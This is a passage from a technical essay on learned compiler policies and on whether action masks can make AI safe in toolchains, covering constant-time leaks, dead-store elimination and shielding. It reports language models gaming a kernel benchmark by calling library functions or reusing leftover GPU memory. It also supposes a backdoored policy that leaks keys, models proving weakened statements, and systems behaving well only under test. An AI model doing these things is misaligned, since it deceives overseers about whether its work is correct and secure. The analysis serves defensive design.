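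where f is the original calculation, f′ is the new one, err measures the difference between their results, and t is the permitted error. Some tolerance is necessary because fusing floating-point operations can change how they round. But this standard is weaker than refinement because it is not transitive. If ten passes in a row each change a result by up to t, the total change could be 10t, and later operations could magnify it. The induction proof therefore doesn't carry over, and engineers have to decide how much error the whole network can tolerate. This puts the fourth condition, a sufficient specification, at risk too.

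The definition covers every input, but the benchmark can only check it by running the original and rewritten graphs and comparing their results. It has 200 tasks with 2,060 graphs in total. The graphs in a task have the same sequence of operations but can differ in array sizes and number formats, so a pass has to handle more than one case.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the highest success rate among the models, with correct results on 61.9% of the graphs, compared with 54.6% for GPT-5.4 and 48.6% for Claude Opus 4.6. TorchInductor's rate was 85.0%. In a separate, larger test of TorchInductor, most failures came from unstable timings, so a failure does not necessarily mean a wrong answer. On average, even the models' correct passes made the graphs slower than running the operations one by one. But in the best case, a graph optimized by a model's pass ran 3.02 times as fast as TorchInductor's code.

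During development, Liu and colleagues also found that 29% to 50% of submissions from the leading models exploited weaknesses in the tests. Most often, a pass called PyTorch's existing functions instead of implementing the optimization. Some passes returned uninitialized memory and still got the right answer, because the benchmark ran the original graph first and PyTorch then gave the faulty pass the same GPU memory, which still held the correct result. Liu and colleagues fixed this by running the new version first. They also inspect the code and monitor it as it runs to block forbidden calls, but acknowledge that their defences may not stop future exploits.

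A pass can also be correct on the graphs in its task and wrong on others that match its pattern. One of the paper's successful passes speeds up masked mean pooling, which averages the vectors for the words in a text and uses a mask to leave out padding. The kernel contains this loop, slightly shortened here:

```cpp
for (int s = 0; s < S; ++s) {
    int offset = s * D + d;
    acc_val  += hidden[offset] * mask[offset];
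    acc_mask += mask[offset];
}
```

`S` is the number of words, `D` is the length of each vector, and `d` is the position in the vector. The loop assumes that the mask has a separate number for every position in every vector. But PyTorch also accepts a mask with one number per word, which it stretches to fit. The pass's pattern specifies the operations but not the size of the mask, so it would match this case too.

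Suppose two words have vectors (1, 2) and (3, 4), and the mask (1, 0) keeps only the first word. The correct average is (1, 2). To compute the second number in the average, the kernel would multiply the 2 by the second word's mask value, 0, and then read past the end of the mask. The paper omits the code that prepares the kernel's inputs, which might stretch the mask or reject it. If that code does neither, the pass is unsound, even though its output in the benchmark was exactly right.

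### Verifying the pass itself

To restore the guarantee, engineers would need to prove that the rewriter preserves behaviour for every graph the matcher accepts and every input. One proof would then cover every later use of the pass. Such a proof is harder than checking a single rewritten program because it must cover all possible sizes and formats. The pooling kernel also contains a loop whose length depends on the input, so a bounded checker could not fully cover it.

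Engineers could instead validate the result each time the pass runs, as in Leroy's Comp″. The compiler often knows the array sizes by then, so the check has fewer cases to cover, but users have to wait for it to finish.

Language models may also be able to help with the proofs. *Machine-Generated, Machine-Checked Proofs for a Verified Compiler (Experience Report)* (2026) proposes that an expert design the proof for one transformation and that a model adapt it to similar ones. Rocq, the proof assistant used to verify CompCert, would check the adapted proofs. The paper suggests that models might eventually generate new transformations and their proofs whenever a compiler needs them.

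However, the model should not choose the statement it proves. It could write a matcher that ignores the size of the mask and then prove the pass correct only for full-sized masks. Rocq would accept that proof, even though it leaves out the case that fails. Trivet, the system in *LLM Translation Validation Automated with Large Language Models and Lean*, avoids this problem by generating the statement automatically from the original and rewritten functions. For a whole pass, the statement would have to come from the matcher and rewriter that the compiler runs.

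## Properties that semantic equivalence does not cover

Even if every transformation is correct, the legality checks are sound and the policy is contained, the fourth condition, a sufficient specification, may not hold. Refinement covers a program's input, output and termination. Users also rely on properties it leaves out, such as a password being erased from memory or a control program finishing on time, and a policy can break these while making only legal choices.

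### A password left in memory

This function reads a password, checks it, and overwrites it with zeros before returning:

```c
void wipe(char *p, int n) {
    for (int i = 0; i < n; i++)
        p[i] = 0;
}

int login(void) {
    char pwd[64];
    read_password(pwd, 64);
    int ok = check(pwd);
    wipe(pwd, 64);
    return ok;
}
```

Programmers overwrite the password in `pwd` with zeros before `login` returns, in case a bug elsewhere in the program exposes old memory. Under C's rules, however, `pwd` stops existing when `login` returns, and nothing reads the zeros before then. A compiler pass called dead-store elimination deletes writes that nothing reads, including these. The new program accepts the same passwords and gives the same output, so it refines the old one. But the password stays on the stack, the memory that holds functions' local variables, until something else overwrites it.

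An inlining policy can influence whether this happens. If the compiler leaves the call to `wipe` in place, it may not detect that the writes are dead, although some compilers can. Once it inlines the call, it can easily detect and delete the writes. A policy rewarded for speed or size would favour inlining here, because deleting the loop makes `login` faster and smaller.

*When scrubbing secrets in memory doesn't work* (Howard, 2002) describes an optimizer that removed a call meant to clear a password. A Sourceware bug report concerns the same pattern in glibc, a widely used C library, where a function clears a user's secret key just before returning. The problem was still common enough in 2017 that *Dead Store Elimination (Still) Considered Harmful* (Yang, Johannesmeyer and colleagues) studied the tricks programmers use to prevent it.

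*The Correctness-Security Gap in Compiler Optimization* (D'Silva, Payer and Song, 2015) uses the term "correctness-security gap" for cases where a sound, correctly implemented optimization breaks a security guarantee in the source code. Inlining can do this even without dead-store elimination. If a function `login` stores a password in a local variable `pwd`, and the compiler inlines `login` into a function that runs for hours, the password may stay in that function's stack memory for hours.

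They trace the gap to what correctness proofs model. In the usual model, local variables vanish when a function returns, but real memory keeps their contents. D’Silva and colleagues therefore define equivalence relative to an observer. In simplified form, a new program q is safe to use in place of p if

for every run of q, there is a run of p that looks the same to the observer

When a compiler deletes the code that overwrites a password with zeros, the change is safe if an observer sees only the program's input and output. It is unsafe if the observer also sees the memory left behind, because the password is still there. The same proof techniques work in both cases, so the guarantee can cover leftover memory if engineers include it in the specification.

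Most programmers instead prevent the compiler from deleting the zeros. Microsoft's libraries have a special function for clearing memory, and MITRE, which maintains a catalogue of software weaknesses, suggests configuring the compiler to keep dead stores where possible. But these measures protect only the buffer that the programmer clears. If the register allocator has spilled part of a key, memory contains a second copy that the programmer cannot refer to in source code. An eviction policy helps decide which values are spilled.

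The compiler is better placed to clear such copies. *Formalization of security* (2026) describes an extension to Jasmin, a language and compiler for cryptographic code, that overwrites stack data before a sensitive computation returns.

Checking the finished program for leaks is much harder than checking it for correctness. Deng and Namjoshi (2016) showed that a compiler can verify in polynomial time that it removed only dead stores. Deciding whether the removal introduced a new leak is undecidable in general. Even for programs with finitely many states it is PSPACE-hard, so there is probably no efficient method. They propose restricting the action set instead of validating the result. Their more cautious form of dead-store elimination is fast and never adds a leak, but it misses some safe removals.

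### Constant-time code

Cryptographic code has to protect a key even from an attacker who can time the program. If a branch depends on a bit of the key, the running time may reveal that bit. A memory address that depends on the key can also leave traces in the processor's cache, which other programs can detect. Programmers therefore write constant-time code, in which neither branches nor memory addresses depend on secrets. This function returns `x` if `bit` is 1 and `y` if it is 0:

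```c
uint32_t choose(uint32_t x, uint32_t y, uint32_t bit) {
    uint32_t mask = -bit;
    return (x & mask) | (y & ~mask);
}
```

The mask is all 1s or all 0s, and the function does the same work either way. But a compiler can recognize the pattern as a choice between two values and replace it with a branch. This is a refinement because the function still returns the same values, but its running time may now depend on `bit`.

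Three recent studies measured how often compilers break constant-time guarantees. *Breaking Bad* (Schneider, Lain and colleagues, 2024) compiled eight cryptographic libraries for six types of processor, ran the compiled code with different keys, and compared the branches taken and memory addresses accessed. *Do Compilers Break Constant-time Guarantees?* (Gerlach, Pietsch and Schwarz, 2025) combined several leak detectors to test libraries and small code samples. *Fun with flags* (Geimer and Maurice, 2025) looked for the compiler passes responsible.

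| Study | Compilers | Optimization levels | Leaks found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schneider and colleagues | GCC 5–13, LLVM 5–18 | `-O0` to `-O3`, `-Ofast`, `-Os`, `-Oz` | secret-dependent branches in 7.5% of 5,716 binaries, secret-dependent addresses in 6.4% |
| Gerlach and colleagues | six, including GCC, Clang and CompCert | `-O0` to `-O3`, `-Ofast`, `-Os` | 1,845 of 12,917 tests |
| Geimer and Maurice | GCC 9 and 13, Clang 12 and 18 | `-O3`, `-Os` | several small examples and two routines in the BearSSL library |

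The second row includes algorithms that leak in the source code, so the compiler did not cause all 1,845. The first row leaves out known source-code leaks, but not every leak it counts would let an attacker recover a key. However, Schneider and colleagues' method can miss leaks. They found compiler-made leaks in five of the eight libraries, including HACL*, whose source code is formally proven to be free of leaks.

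Turning off optimization does not prevent all leaks. Schneider and colleagues found some even at `-O0`, and Gerlach and colleagues found that GCC produced slightly more leaks at lower optimization levels than at higher ones. Compilation can also remove leaks by accident. Of Gerlach and colleagues' samples that leaked in the source code, 56% compiled to leak-free programs.

### How a profitable choice reveals a key

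One of the BearSSL leaks shows why a policy has no reason to avoid such choices. During RSA decryption, which uses the private key, the library has to fetch one row of a table without revealing which one, so it reads every row and uses a mask to keep the right one. In simplified form:

```c
for (u = 1; u < rows; u++) {
    mask = -EQ(u, secret);
    for (v = 1; v < len; v++)
        out[v] |= mask & row[v];
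    row += len;
}
```

`EQ` returns 1 if its arguments are equal and 0 otherwise. Geimer and Maurice followed this code through Clang 18 at `-O3`:

1. Clang inlines `EQ` and replaces the mask with an IR instruction that selects one of two values. The code is still constant-time.
2. The result of the comparison can't change during the inner loop, so a pass called loop unswitching moves the test outside that loop and turns it into a branch.
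3. The program now skips the inner loop for every row except the secret one.

If `rows` is 16, the inner loop runs at most once instead of 15 times, so a policy rewarded for speed would learn to make this optimization more often. A reward for code size would not discourage it, since neither reward measures whether the key leaks.

When Geimer and Maurice turned off loop unswitching, vectorization introduced a different secret-dependent branch. When they turned off vectorization too, a later pass replaced a constant-time instruction with a jump because the jump could save a memory access. The code stayed constant-time only after they turned off that pass as well.

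In a similar BearSSL routine for digital signatures, loop unrolling prevented one of these leaks by allowing a different kind of vectorization, and the leak appeared when unrolling was off. A policy can therefore also cause a leak by not applying an optimization.

Function boundaries can also affect whether compilers introduce secret-dependent operations. Schneider and colleagues made harmless-looking changes to masking code that every compiler had handled safely. Moving part of the code into its own function was enough to make compilers introduce such operations. An inlining policy routinely changes function boundaries.

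### Bringing secrets under the guarantee

The proof that any policy is safe works for any relation that is reflexive and transitive, so engineers can extend it to constant-time code. Write L(p, x, k) for the sequence of branches and memory addresses that program p produces on public input x and secret k. The program is constant-time if

L(p, x, k) = L(p, x, k′) for every x, k and k′

A stronger relation than refinement requires that q refine p and that q be constant-time if p is. This relation is reflexive and transitive too, so if every transformation satisfies it, a constant-time program stays constant-time under any policy. The compiler can still make the program faster, as long as the new program's branches and memory addresses don't depend on the secret.

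*Formal Verification of a Constant-Time Preserving C Compiler* (Barthe, Blazy and colleagues, 2020) proved that a modified version of CompCert keeps constant-time code constant-time. The proof extended the formal definitions of CompCert's IRs to record what a program leaks, and reused much of the original correctness proof. *Formalization of security* reports a machine-checked proof of the same property for Jasmin's compiler. *KEM-IND-CCA-Preserving Compilation of Jasmin's ML-KEM* (2025) shows that this compiler preserves every security property that cryptographers define as a game against an attacker. But Jasmin's compiler performs few optimizations, so a learned policy would have little to decide.

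Jasmin also leaves out spilling, one of the main choices a register allocator makes. Processors predict which way a branch will go and start executing that path early, and an attacker can sometimes detect traces of work that the processor later discards. *dfence* (2026) explains that spilling adds memory operations that can leak secrets in this way. According to *SNIP* (2024), Jasmin avoids the problem by making programmers choose whether each variable goes in a register or on the stack.

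Even the stronger relation protects only against the leaks that L records. On some processors, division takes longer for some numbers than for others, and this difference does not appear in the branches and addresses that L records. *Smooth, Integrated Proofs of Cryptographic Constant Time for Nondeterministic Programs and Compilers* (2025) reports that compilers' use of variable-time division instructions led to exploitable flaws in code for the encryption schemes Kyber and HQC. To cover such leaks, L would also have to record the operands of each division.

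For compilers without such a proof, engineers can remove the harmful options. Geimer and Maurice turned off three optimizations in Clang and three in GCC, which removed every leak that the compilers had added to constant-time code in their tests. BearSSL compiled with Clang slowed the most, by 3.3% on average, but the results varied too much for the slowdown to be significant. Geimer and Maurice disabled loop unswitching in Clang by setting its threshold so that the optimization never looked profitable. A learned policy that replaced this threshold would undo the protection, so the restriction has to be in the action mask.

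*Preventing Timing Side-Channels via Security-Aware Just-In-Time Compilation* (2022) proves a theorem much like the one for learned policies, for compilers that optimize a program while it runs, based on its behavior so far. If the compiler is suitably restricted, a constant-time program remains constant-time under every allowed sequence of compiler decisions.

A narrower restriction could apply only to operations that the programmer marks. *Introducing constant-time support for LLVM to protect cryptographic code* (2025), from the security company Trail of Bits, describes a built-in operation, `__builtin_ct_select`, that LLVM must keep constant-time. Developers were still reviewing the change in May 2026, when Arsenault commented on its tests (*Add __builtin_ct_select for constant-time selection*, 2026).

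Otherwise, engineers have to test the finished program. *FreeSBee* (2026), for instance, uses a static analyser to compare a program's best-case and worst-case running times, and also applies a statistical test to real timings. These results apply only to the program tested, so engineers would have to repeat the tests after every retraining.

### Dormant undefined behaviour

Refinement promises nothing about a program that executes an undefined operation. Many programs do this without anyone noticing, and a new policy can expose the mistake. This code tries to detect whether `x` is the largest possible integer:

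```c
int next(int x) { return x + 1; }

int is_last(int x) {
    return next(x) < x;
}
```

If the compiler does not inline `next`, adding 1 to 2,147,483,647, the largest signed 32-bit integer, typically wraps around to −2,147,483,648. `is_last` then returns 1, as the programmer intended. If the compiler inlines `next`, the comparison becomes `x + 1 < x`. Signed overflow is undefined in C, so the compiler may treat this comparison as always false, in which case `is_last` returns 0 for every `x`.

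Both programs are legal translations, but if `is_last` protects a buffer from overflowing, a changed inlining decision has removed a security check. D'Silva and colleagues note that optimizations based on undefined behaviour have created exploitable vulnerabilities in the Linux kernel. Xu, Lu and colleagues (2023) point out in *Silent Bugs Matter* that people disagree about who is at fault, because compiler developers expect programmers to follow the language's rules strictly, while programmers may assume that their code is secure.

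Engineers can extend the guarantee to some of these cases by defining the behaviour. The `-fwrapv` option in GCC and Clang makes signed overflow wrap around, so `is_last` has one correct answer for every `x`, and ordinary refinement preserves it. Many other errors, such as reading past the end of an array, have no such option, so programmers have to find and fix them. Compiling a program with many random inlining decisions would also help find these errors. If the outputs differ and the compiler is correct, the program may have a dormant bug.

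### Floating-point results

Flags such as `-Ofast` openly allow the compiler to change floating-point results, but a policy can sometimes change them under a compiler's default settings. Many processors have a fused instruction that calculates `a * b + c` and rounds once, instead of rounding after the multiplication and again after the addition. GCC may use this instruction by default on 64-bit ARM processors. Consider:

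```c
double mul(double a, double b) { return a * b; }
double f(double a, double b, double c) { return mul(a, b) + c; }
```

Let `a` and `b` both be 1 + 2⁻³⁰, and let `c` be −(1 + 2⁻²⁹). The exact product is

1 + 2⁻²⁹ + 2⁻⁶⁰

Without inlining, `mul` rounds its result to fit a 64-bit number, which drops the last term, and `f` returns 0. If the compiler inlines `mul` and uses the fused instruction, `f` returns 2⁻⁶⁰, or about 8.7 × 10⁻¹⁹. The difference is tiny, but the program may then test whether the result is zero.

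The fused result is more accurate, but GCC's rules permit both. A specification that allows only one result for each operation would make refinement sufficient again. Engineers can get this in GCC and Clang with `-ffp-contract=off`, which prevents the compiler from fusing operations, though the program may then run slightly slower. Where some variation is acceptable, they have to measure whether the final results are accurate enough.

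### Stack use and worst-case running time

Small embedded devices often have only a few kilobytes of stack, and inlining can use it up. Suppose that a function `parse` calls itself up to 20 levels deep and needs 48 bytes of stack per level. If it finds an error, it calls `report`, which needs a 512-byte buffer. Without inlining, the most stack that the program needs is

20 × 48 + 512 = 1,472 bytes

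If the compiler inlines `report` into `parse`, every level may reserve room for the buffer, even if there is never an error:

20 × (48 + 512) = 11,200 bytes

On a device with 4,096 bytes of stack, the second version can overwrite other data or crash. It still counts as a refinement because Leroy's model assumes infinite memory. LLVM's limit on code growth would not prevent this either, because it is measured in instructions, not bytes of stack.

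Running time raises a similar problem when a program has a deadline. A brake controller may have to respond within a millisecond every time, however fast it is on average. A policy rewarded for average speed learns to move slow operations, such as register spills, from code that runs often to code that runs rarely. In an embedded system, the rarely run code may be the emergency response, which is also the slowest path, so the move would lengthen the worst-case running time while improving the average.

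A stronger specification can cover both properties. *Formalization of security* describes a version of CompCert instrumented to prove limits on the stack use of machine code, and a verified worst-case execution time analysis built on CompCert. The compiler could run such an analysis on each program and fall back to a known safe version if the result exceeded the limit. This would work for any policy. However, bounds on running time also need an accurate model of the processor, and caches and branch prediction make modern processors hard to model. Without such a model, engineers have to rely on measurements, which may miss the worst case.

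### Reproducible builds and debugging

A build is reproducible if anyone who compiles the same source code with the same tools gets exactly the same file. This lets outsiders verify that a published program was built from its published source. Schneider and colleagues suggest that maintainers of cryptographic libraries could release binaries certified as leak-free, and note that reproducible builds would make this more useful.

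Refinement does not require reproducibility, since two different files can both refine the same source. Fixing the model's weights and removing randomness eliminates most of the variation between builds, but floating-point arithmetic can still cause some. If two processors sum a network's values in different orders, rounding could change a close decision. Engineers can avoid this by using integer arithmetic in the model or by fixing the order of every operation. Anyone who repeats the build also needs the same model, so its weights have to be available along with the compiler. Hand-written code can also make output vary between builds, as LLVM's `gvn-sink` pass did when it sorted code by memory address.

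Debugging gets harder when the compiler merges functions and deletes variables. Debug information, which links machine code to source code, partly offsets this. Geimer and Maurice used it to trace leaks to individual source lines even after inlining. But Schneider and colleagues could not always filter their results by function name, because compilers had often removed the names.

A stronger equivalence relation could require a debugger to show the same variables at the same lines, but this would forbid most useful optimizations. The practical choices are to limit optimization in code that engineers expect to debug, or to measure how many variables remain visible and keep that number above a minimum.

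### What is particular to learned policies

Hand-written heuristics cause all of these problems too. The studies of constant-time code tested compilers with hand-written heuristics, not learned inliners or register allocators, so there is no direct evidence that learned policies leak more. Engineers who tune a threshold on benchmarks also look at speed and ignore leaks. Schneider and colleagues found more leaks from LLVM 12 onwards, when its developers improved how it simplifies masks, a change that involved no training.

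A learned policy, however, searches for profitable choices much more thoroughly than an engineer can. In the BearSSL example, the leak and the speedup have the same cause, so any search that finds the speedup also introduces the leak. Retraining can also change thousands of decisions at once, for reasons that nobody can read from the weights. An engineer who changes a hand-written rule may be just as surprised by the result, but can see which rule changed.

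A malicious policy would be a greater concern. If the guarantee covers only refinement, an attacker's model could do worse than produce slow or bloated programs. An attacker could train a model to make normal decisions on most code but decisions that leak secrets on code that resembles a cryptographic library. The compiled program would pass every functional test and might even run faster. A model that receives embeddings of the code would probably recognize such libraries more easily than one that receives only a few counts.

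Adding a leak test to the reward would discourage obvious leaks, but a policy could still learn to cause leaks that the test misses. Schneider and colleagues' test, for example, compares only eight runs of each program. For code that handles secrets, it is safer to remove the harmful options before the policy chooses.

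## Whether the design can serve as a safety architecture for AI in toolchains

A compiler is one part of a toolchain, the set of programs that developers use to build, test and release software. Zhang and colleagues note that language models now help developers at every stage of this work. If ordinary code can make any compiler policy safe, the same design might make a model safe in the rest of the toolchain.

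For that to follow, four things have to be true of a task:

1. It splits into a set of permitted actions and a choice among them.
2. Ordinary code can check whether an action is permitted, without trusting the model.
3. The permitted actions include enough useful ones.
4. Every important harm lies outside the permitted set.

In a compiler, the four conditions for the refinement proof cover everything on this list except usefulness, which matters because a model with no permitted actions is safe but does no work.

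### Schedules in Halide

Halide is a language for processing images and other arrays, and its users include YouTube and Adobe Photoshop. A Halide program has two parts. The algorithm defines what to calculate, and the schedule defines when to calculate each value and where to store it. Reinking, Bernstein and Ragan-Kelley (2022), in *Formal Semantics for the Halide Language*, use an algorithm like this one as an example:

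```text
g(x) = ...
f(x) = g(x) + g(x + 1)
```

To produce `f(0)` to `f(5)`, the program needs `g(0)` to `g(6)`. It could follow any of these schedules:

- Calculate all seven values of `g`, then all six values of `f`.
- Calculate `f` in two groups of three, with the values of `g` that each group needs. Both groups need `g(3)`, so the program calculates it twice, but the groups can run in parallel.
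- Calculate `f` in two groups of four, because the processor handles four numbers at once. The program then also produces `f(6)` and `f(7)` from uninitialized memory. These two values are meaningless, but nobody asked for them.

Reinking and colleagues proved that under any valid schedule, the program stays within its own memory and gives the algorithm's results for the requested values, unless the algorithm itself contains an error or the program stops at a failed run-time check. Like the refinement proof, their proof shows that each step preserves correctness, but it compares every version with the original algorithm instead of the previous version. The traditional way to prove loop transformations correct covers only reordering a program's operations, but a Halide schedule can also repeat calculations or add extra ones.

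The theorem applies no matter who writes the schedule, so it would cover schedules written by a model as well as those written by programmers. But it makes an exception for failed checks, and a hostile model could easily exploit this. A schedule can assert that an array has a certain size, and the program stops if the assertion is false. An engineer who let a model write schedules would have to leave such assertions out of the model's action set.

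Halide had been in industrial use for nearly a decade, yet work on the proof exposed several faults. The compiler did not stop certain loops from running in parallel, so their results could vary from run to run. Some schedules that calculated extra values could also crash a program by dividing by zero, even if the algorithm itself never divided by zero. Halide's developers fixed this by defining division by zero to return zero.

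The theorem covers only the core of the language and leaves out features such as scheduling for GPUs. Reinking and colleagues learned from the developers of Tiramisu, the compiler behind COMPILOT, that it lacked the safety checks for one kind of transformation. COMPILOT doesn't offer that transformation to its model, but the missing checks show that a language can be designed to separate scheduling from correctness without enforcing the separation.

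### Hints for database queries

A database query specifies which data to return, and the database's optimizer decides how to find it. To match two tables, the optimizer can use a simple loop join, which compares every row of one with every row of the other. With 1,000 rows in one table and a million in the other, that takes a billion comparisons. It can also use a hash join, which builds a lookup table first and then handles each row about once.

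In *Bao*, Marcus, Negi and colleagues (2020) trained a neural network to guide an existing database optimizer. Each of Bao's 48 sets of hints restricts the optimizer to certain methods. The optimizer makes one plan for each set, the network predicts each plan's performance, and the database runs the plan that Bao selects. On one type of cloud machine, Bao cut the time for 5,000 queries from over six hours with PostgreSQL's own optimizer to just over three. The cost, including training, fell from $4.60 to $2.20. Against a commercial database, Bao saved only about 20%.

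Bao's developers tried a larger action set that let it combine parts of plans from different hint sets, but they could not get the model to converge. With this set, a query that joins ten tables could have up to 48 × 2¹⁰ = 49,152 options.

Bao's correctness depends on every valid set of hints leading to the right answer. In *Detecting Logic Bugs of Join Optimizations in DBMS*, Tang, Wu and colleagues (2026) ran the same database queries with different hints and checked the results. They knew what each join should return because they had made the tables by splitting one wide table into several smaller ones. In 24 hours they found 115 bugs in four databases. In one MySQL bug, a hash join treated 0 and −0 as different numbers and returned nothing, while a loop join gave the right answer.

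The newest MySQL version in the tests dates from early 2022, so its developers have probably fixed many of these bugs. But the results show that Bao's assumption can fail, and a policy that learned to prefer hash joins would have triggered the MySQL bug more often.

Slow queries are a more common problem. Marcus and colleagues found that turning off loop joins made one query three times as fast and another almost 50 times slower. When a customer is waiting for an answer, a 50-fold slowdown is an important harm, and permitted choices can cause it. *HERO* (2024) describes how Microsoft's QO-Advisor reduces this risk in production by changing only one hint at a time and testing the results. The one-hint limit also rules out some of the best combinations.

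*The Unreasonable Effectiveness of LLMs for Query Optimization* (2024) applies a language model to the same choice and gives the same warning about bad hints. According to *Training-Free Query Optimization via LLM-Based Plan Similarity* (2025), several other successors to Bao also keep the database's own optimizer.

### Refactorings and proofs

Refactoring means reorganizing code without changing what it does. In a common refactoring called Extract Method, a developer moves some statements out of a long method (Java's term for a function inside a class) into a new one. *EM-Assist* (2024) describes a tool that asks a language model which statements to move. The developer's editing software, or IDE, then does the moving. Consider these lines:

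```java
int lo = min(data);
int hi = max(data);
draw(lo, hi);
```

A model might suggest moving the first two lines into a new method. A simple extraction fails because the third line needs both numbers those lines produce, and a Java method can return only one value. Moving all three lines works.

In *Together We Go Further*, Pomian, Bellur and colleagues (2024) classed 76.3% of the model's suggestions as hallucinations, a figure that includes the 18.9% that were not useful, such as moving the entire body of a method. After filtering and ranking the suggestions, their tool still matched the original developer's refactoring in 53.4% of cases, compared with 39.4% for the best earlier tool. The model contributes judgments about which code belongs together, which are hard to write as rules. However, the IDE's refactoring code has not been proved correct, so it is part of the trusted base.

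Proof search fits the design even better. A model can propose anything, because proof assistants such as Lean and Rocq check proofs with a small program, called the kernel, that accepts only valid ones.

*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, an essay on formal methods and AI safety, reports that success rates on miniF2F, a set of competition-style mathematics problems, rose from 26% to 63% in a year. Later systems score much higher. The kernel's guarantee does not depend on the models, so it does not weaken as they improve.

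The kernel can't check whether someone has stated the right theorem. Suppose an engineer wants to verify a sorting function and states only that its output is in order. A function that always returns an empty list meets that requirement. The engineer also has to state that the output contains the same items as the input.

### Tasks that are meant to change behaviour

In all these cases, a precise reference exists before the model starts work: a Halide algorithm, a query, an existing program or a theorem. Many toolchain jobs have no such reference, or have one that the model is supposed to depart from.

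Bug fixing is a good example. This function gives the number of days in February:

```c
int days_in_february(int year) {
    return year % 4 == 0 ? 29 : 28;
}
```

A user reports that it returns 29 for 2100, which is not a leap year. Refinement forbids any fix, because a refinement of this function must also return 29. The specification therefore needs an exception. The bug report suggests an obvious one: the result may change for 2100 and must stay the same for every other year. A checker with that rule would accept this fix:

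```c
if (year == 2100) return 28;
```

It would reject the correct fix, which also changes the results for 1900, 2200 and 2300. To write a better exception, the engineer has to know the full leap-year rule, and writing that rule into the exception is nearly the same work as writing the fix.

When a model adds a feature, the old program can serve as a partial reference. Suppose an online shop introduces discount codes. A checker could require that an order without a discount code costs the same as before. That check doesn't cover the discounts themselves, so the new program might accept an expired code or apply one twice. The shop's engineers have to specify the rules for discounts too, or review the model's changes themselves.

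Upgrading a dependency, an outside library that a program uses, looks more like a compiler decision because the published versions form a short list and a package manager can reject those whose stated requirements conflict. But a new version can meet those requirements and still behave differently. Requiring identical behaviour would defeat the purpose of many upgrades, such as those that fix a security flaw. A company can reduce the risk by limiting the list to versions with a valid signature and no known vulnerabilities, but the model might still choose one that breaks the program.

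Whether the design can make testing safe depends on what the model decides. If the tests are independent, they give the same results in any order, so a model can safely run those most likely to fail first. It can also safely skip a test if the build system can prove that a change doesn't affect the test's result.

If a change could affect only 200 of a project's 10,000 tests, skipping the other 9,800 is safe. To save more time, a model might also skip 150 of the 200 because they will probably pass. If only one test would catch a new bug, a model that chose those 150 at random would miss the bug 75% of the time, and a hostile model would skip that test deliberately.

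### Shields for reinforcement learning

Researchers who train controllers for robots and vehicles use a technique similar to the action mask. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) describes a shield, a program that keeps a learning agent from taking unsafe actions. A shield can either give the agent a list of safe actions before it chooses or replace an unsafe choice afterwards. In both versions, the safety guarantee doesn't depend on how the agent learns.

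One of their examples is a car heading for a cliff, which has to brake long before it reaches the edge. Suppose the car can change its speed by at most 1 in each step, and then moves as many metres as its new speed. It is travelling at speed 3 with 6 metres left, so it can choose speed 2, 3 or 4. Speed 4 would leave it 2 metres from the edge, but it could then slow only to 3, so it would go over.

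At speed 3, the car would have 3 metres left and could still stop by slowing to 2, then 1, then 0. In general, speed v is safe only if the distance left is at least

v + (v − 1) + … + 1 = v(v + 1) / 2

This is 10 metres for speed 4 and 6 metres for speed 3, so the shield permits speeds 2 and 3.

A compiler has a correct program after every legal transformation, so it can always stop there and doesn't have to plan ahead like this for the sake of correctness. The car has to plan ahead because it can't stop at once, and some actions that do no immediate damage make a later accident unavoidable.

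The shield also needs a model of the car and the road. If the car chooses speed 3 and the brakes then fail for a single step, the car goes over the cliff even though the shield approved every action. Alshiekh and colleagues require the model to be conservative, meaning that it allows for everything the real environment might do, but it doesn't have to be exact. With a model that allowed for brake failures, the shield would permit only lower speeds.

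*Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes software that automatically produces the model for simulated grid worlds, such as one in which an agent crosses slippery ground near lava, and computes the shield once before training. This is possible because the simulator's rules define everything that can happen. A compiler has a similar advantage because it works on a language with defined rules. A tool that installs software on live servers lacks this advantage, since other software, users and hardware faults also affect the outcome.

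### Guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, want this kind of assurance for powerful AI systems that act in the world. Their proposal has three parts:

- A world model describes mathematically how the system affects its surroundings.
- A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable.
- A verifier shows that the system meets the specification according to the world model. It may produce a proof, or a limit on the probability of failure.

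CompCert fits this pattern on a small scale. Its world model is the formal definition of C and of machine code, its specification is refinement, and its verifier is Rocq.

Dalrymple and colleagues argue that testing alone can't provide enough assurance. Testers evaluated ChatGPT for months, but users found ways around its safeguards within a day of its release. A system might also recognize when it is being tested and behave well only then. The group compares AI today with early bridge building. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and better theory later cut the failure rate to under 0.4% per decade.

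Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintained a widely used software testing library, makes two main technical objections in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*. One is that even a small language model is far too large to verify. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to prove facts about a network's weights, but it doesn't affect a design that treats the network as a black box.

His other objection is that the proposal only moves the problem, because someone still has to show that the world model matches reality. Andrew Dickson makes a similar point in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (quoted in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*), using the software that helped land the Perseverance rover on Mars. Engineers had verified the software's internal design, but their guarantee did not cover the landing itself or even a defective transistor in the computer.

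The essay replies that a world model can be useful without being exact. To guarantee that a machine won't overheat, for example, the model only has to establish that the temperature stays below a limit, not predict the temperature itself. A monitor can also compare the model with what actually happens and switch to a cautious backup controller if they diverge.

The two sides also disagree about whether DNA synthesis machines could verify that a sequence is safe for humans, as Tegmark and Omohundro had proposed. Hatfield-Dodds says this would take something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology. The essay replies that a checker could instead accept a virus's sequence only if it established that none of the virus's proteins could let it into a human cell. This would also block some useful gene therapies. A commenter on Dickson's essay complains that Dickson attacks much more ambitious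 modelling than the proposals call for.

A conservative model is the right goal, and compilers use the same approach when they reject a transformation they can't prove legal. But the reply doesn't show that anyone can build such a model for a complicated environment, or that it would permit enough useful actions.

Learning the world model from data would save work but put a learned component back into the trusted base. Yu's *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) surveys 163 works and concludes that accurate predictions aren't enough to establish that a world model is safe. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes that agents learn models that software can analyse formally. It cites early results on parts of the problem, but presents the full proposal as a vision for future research.

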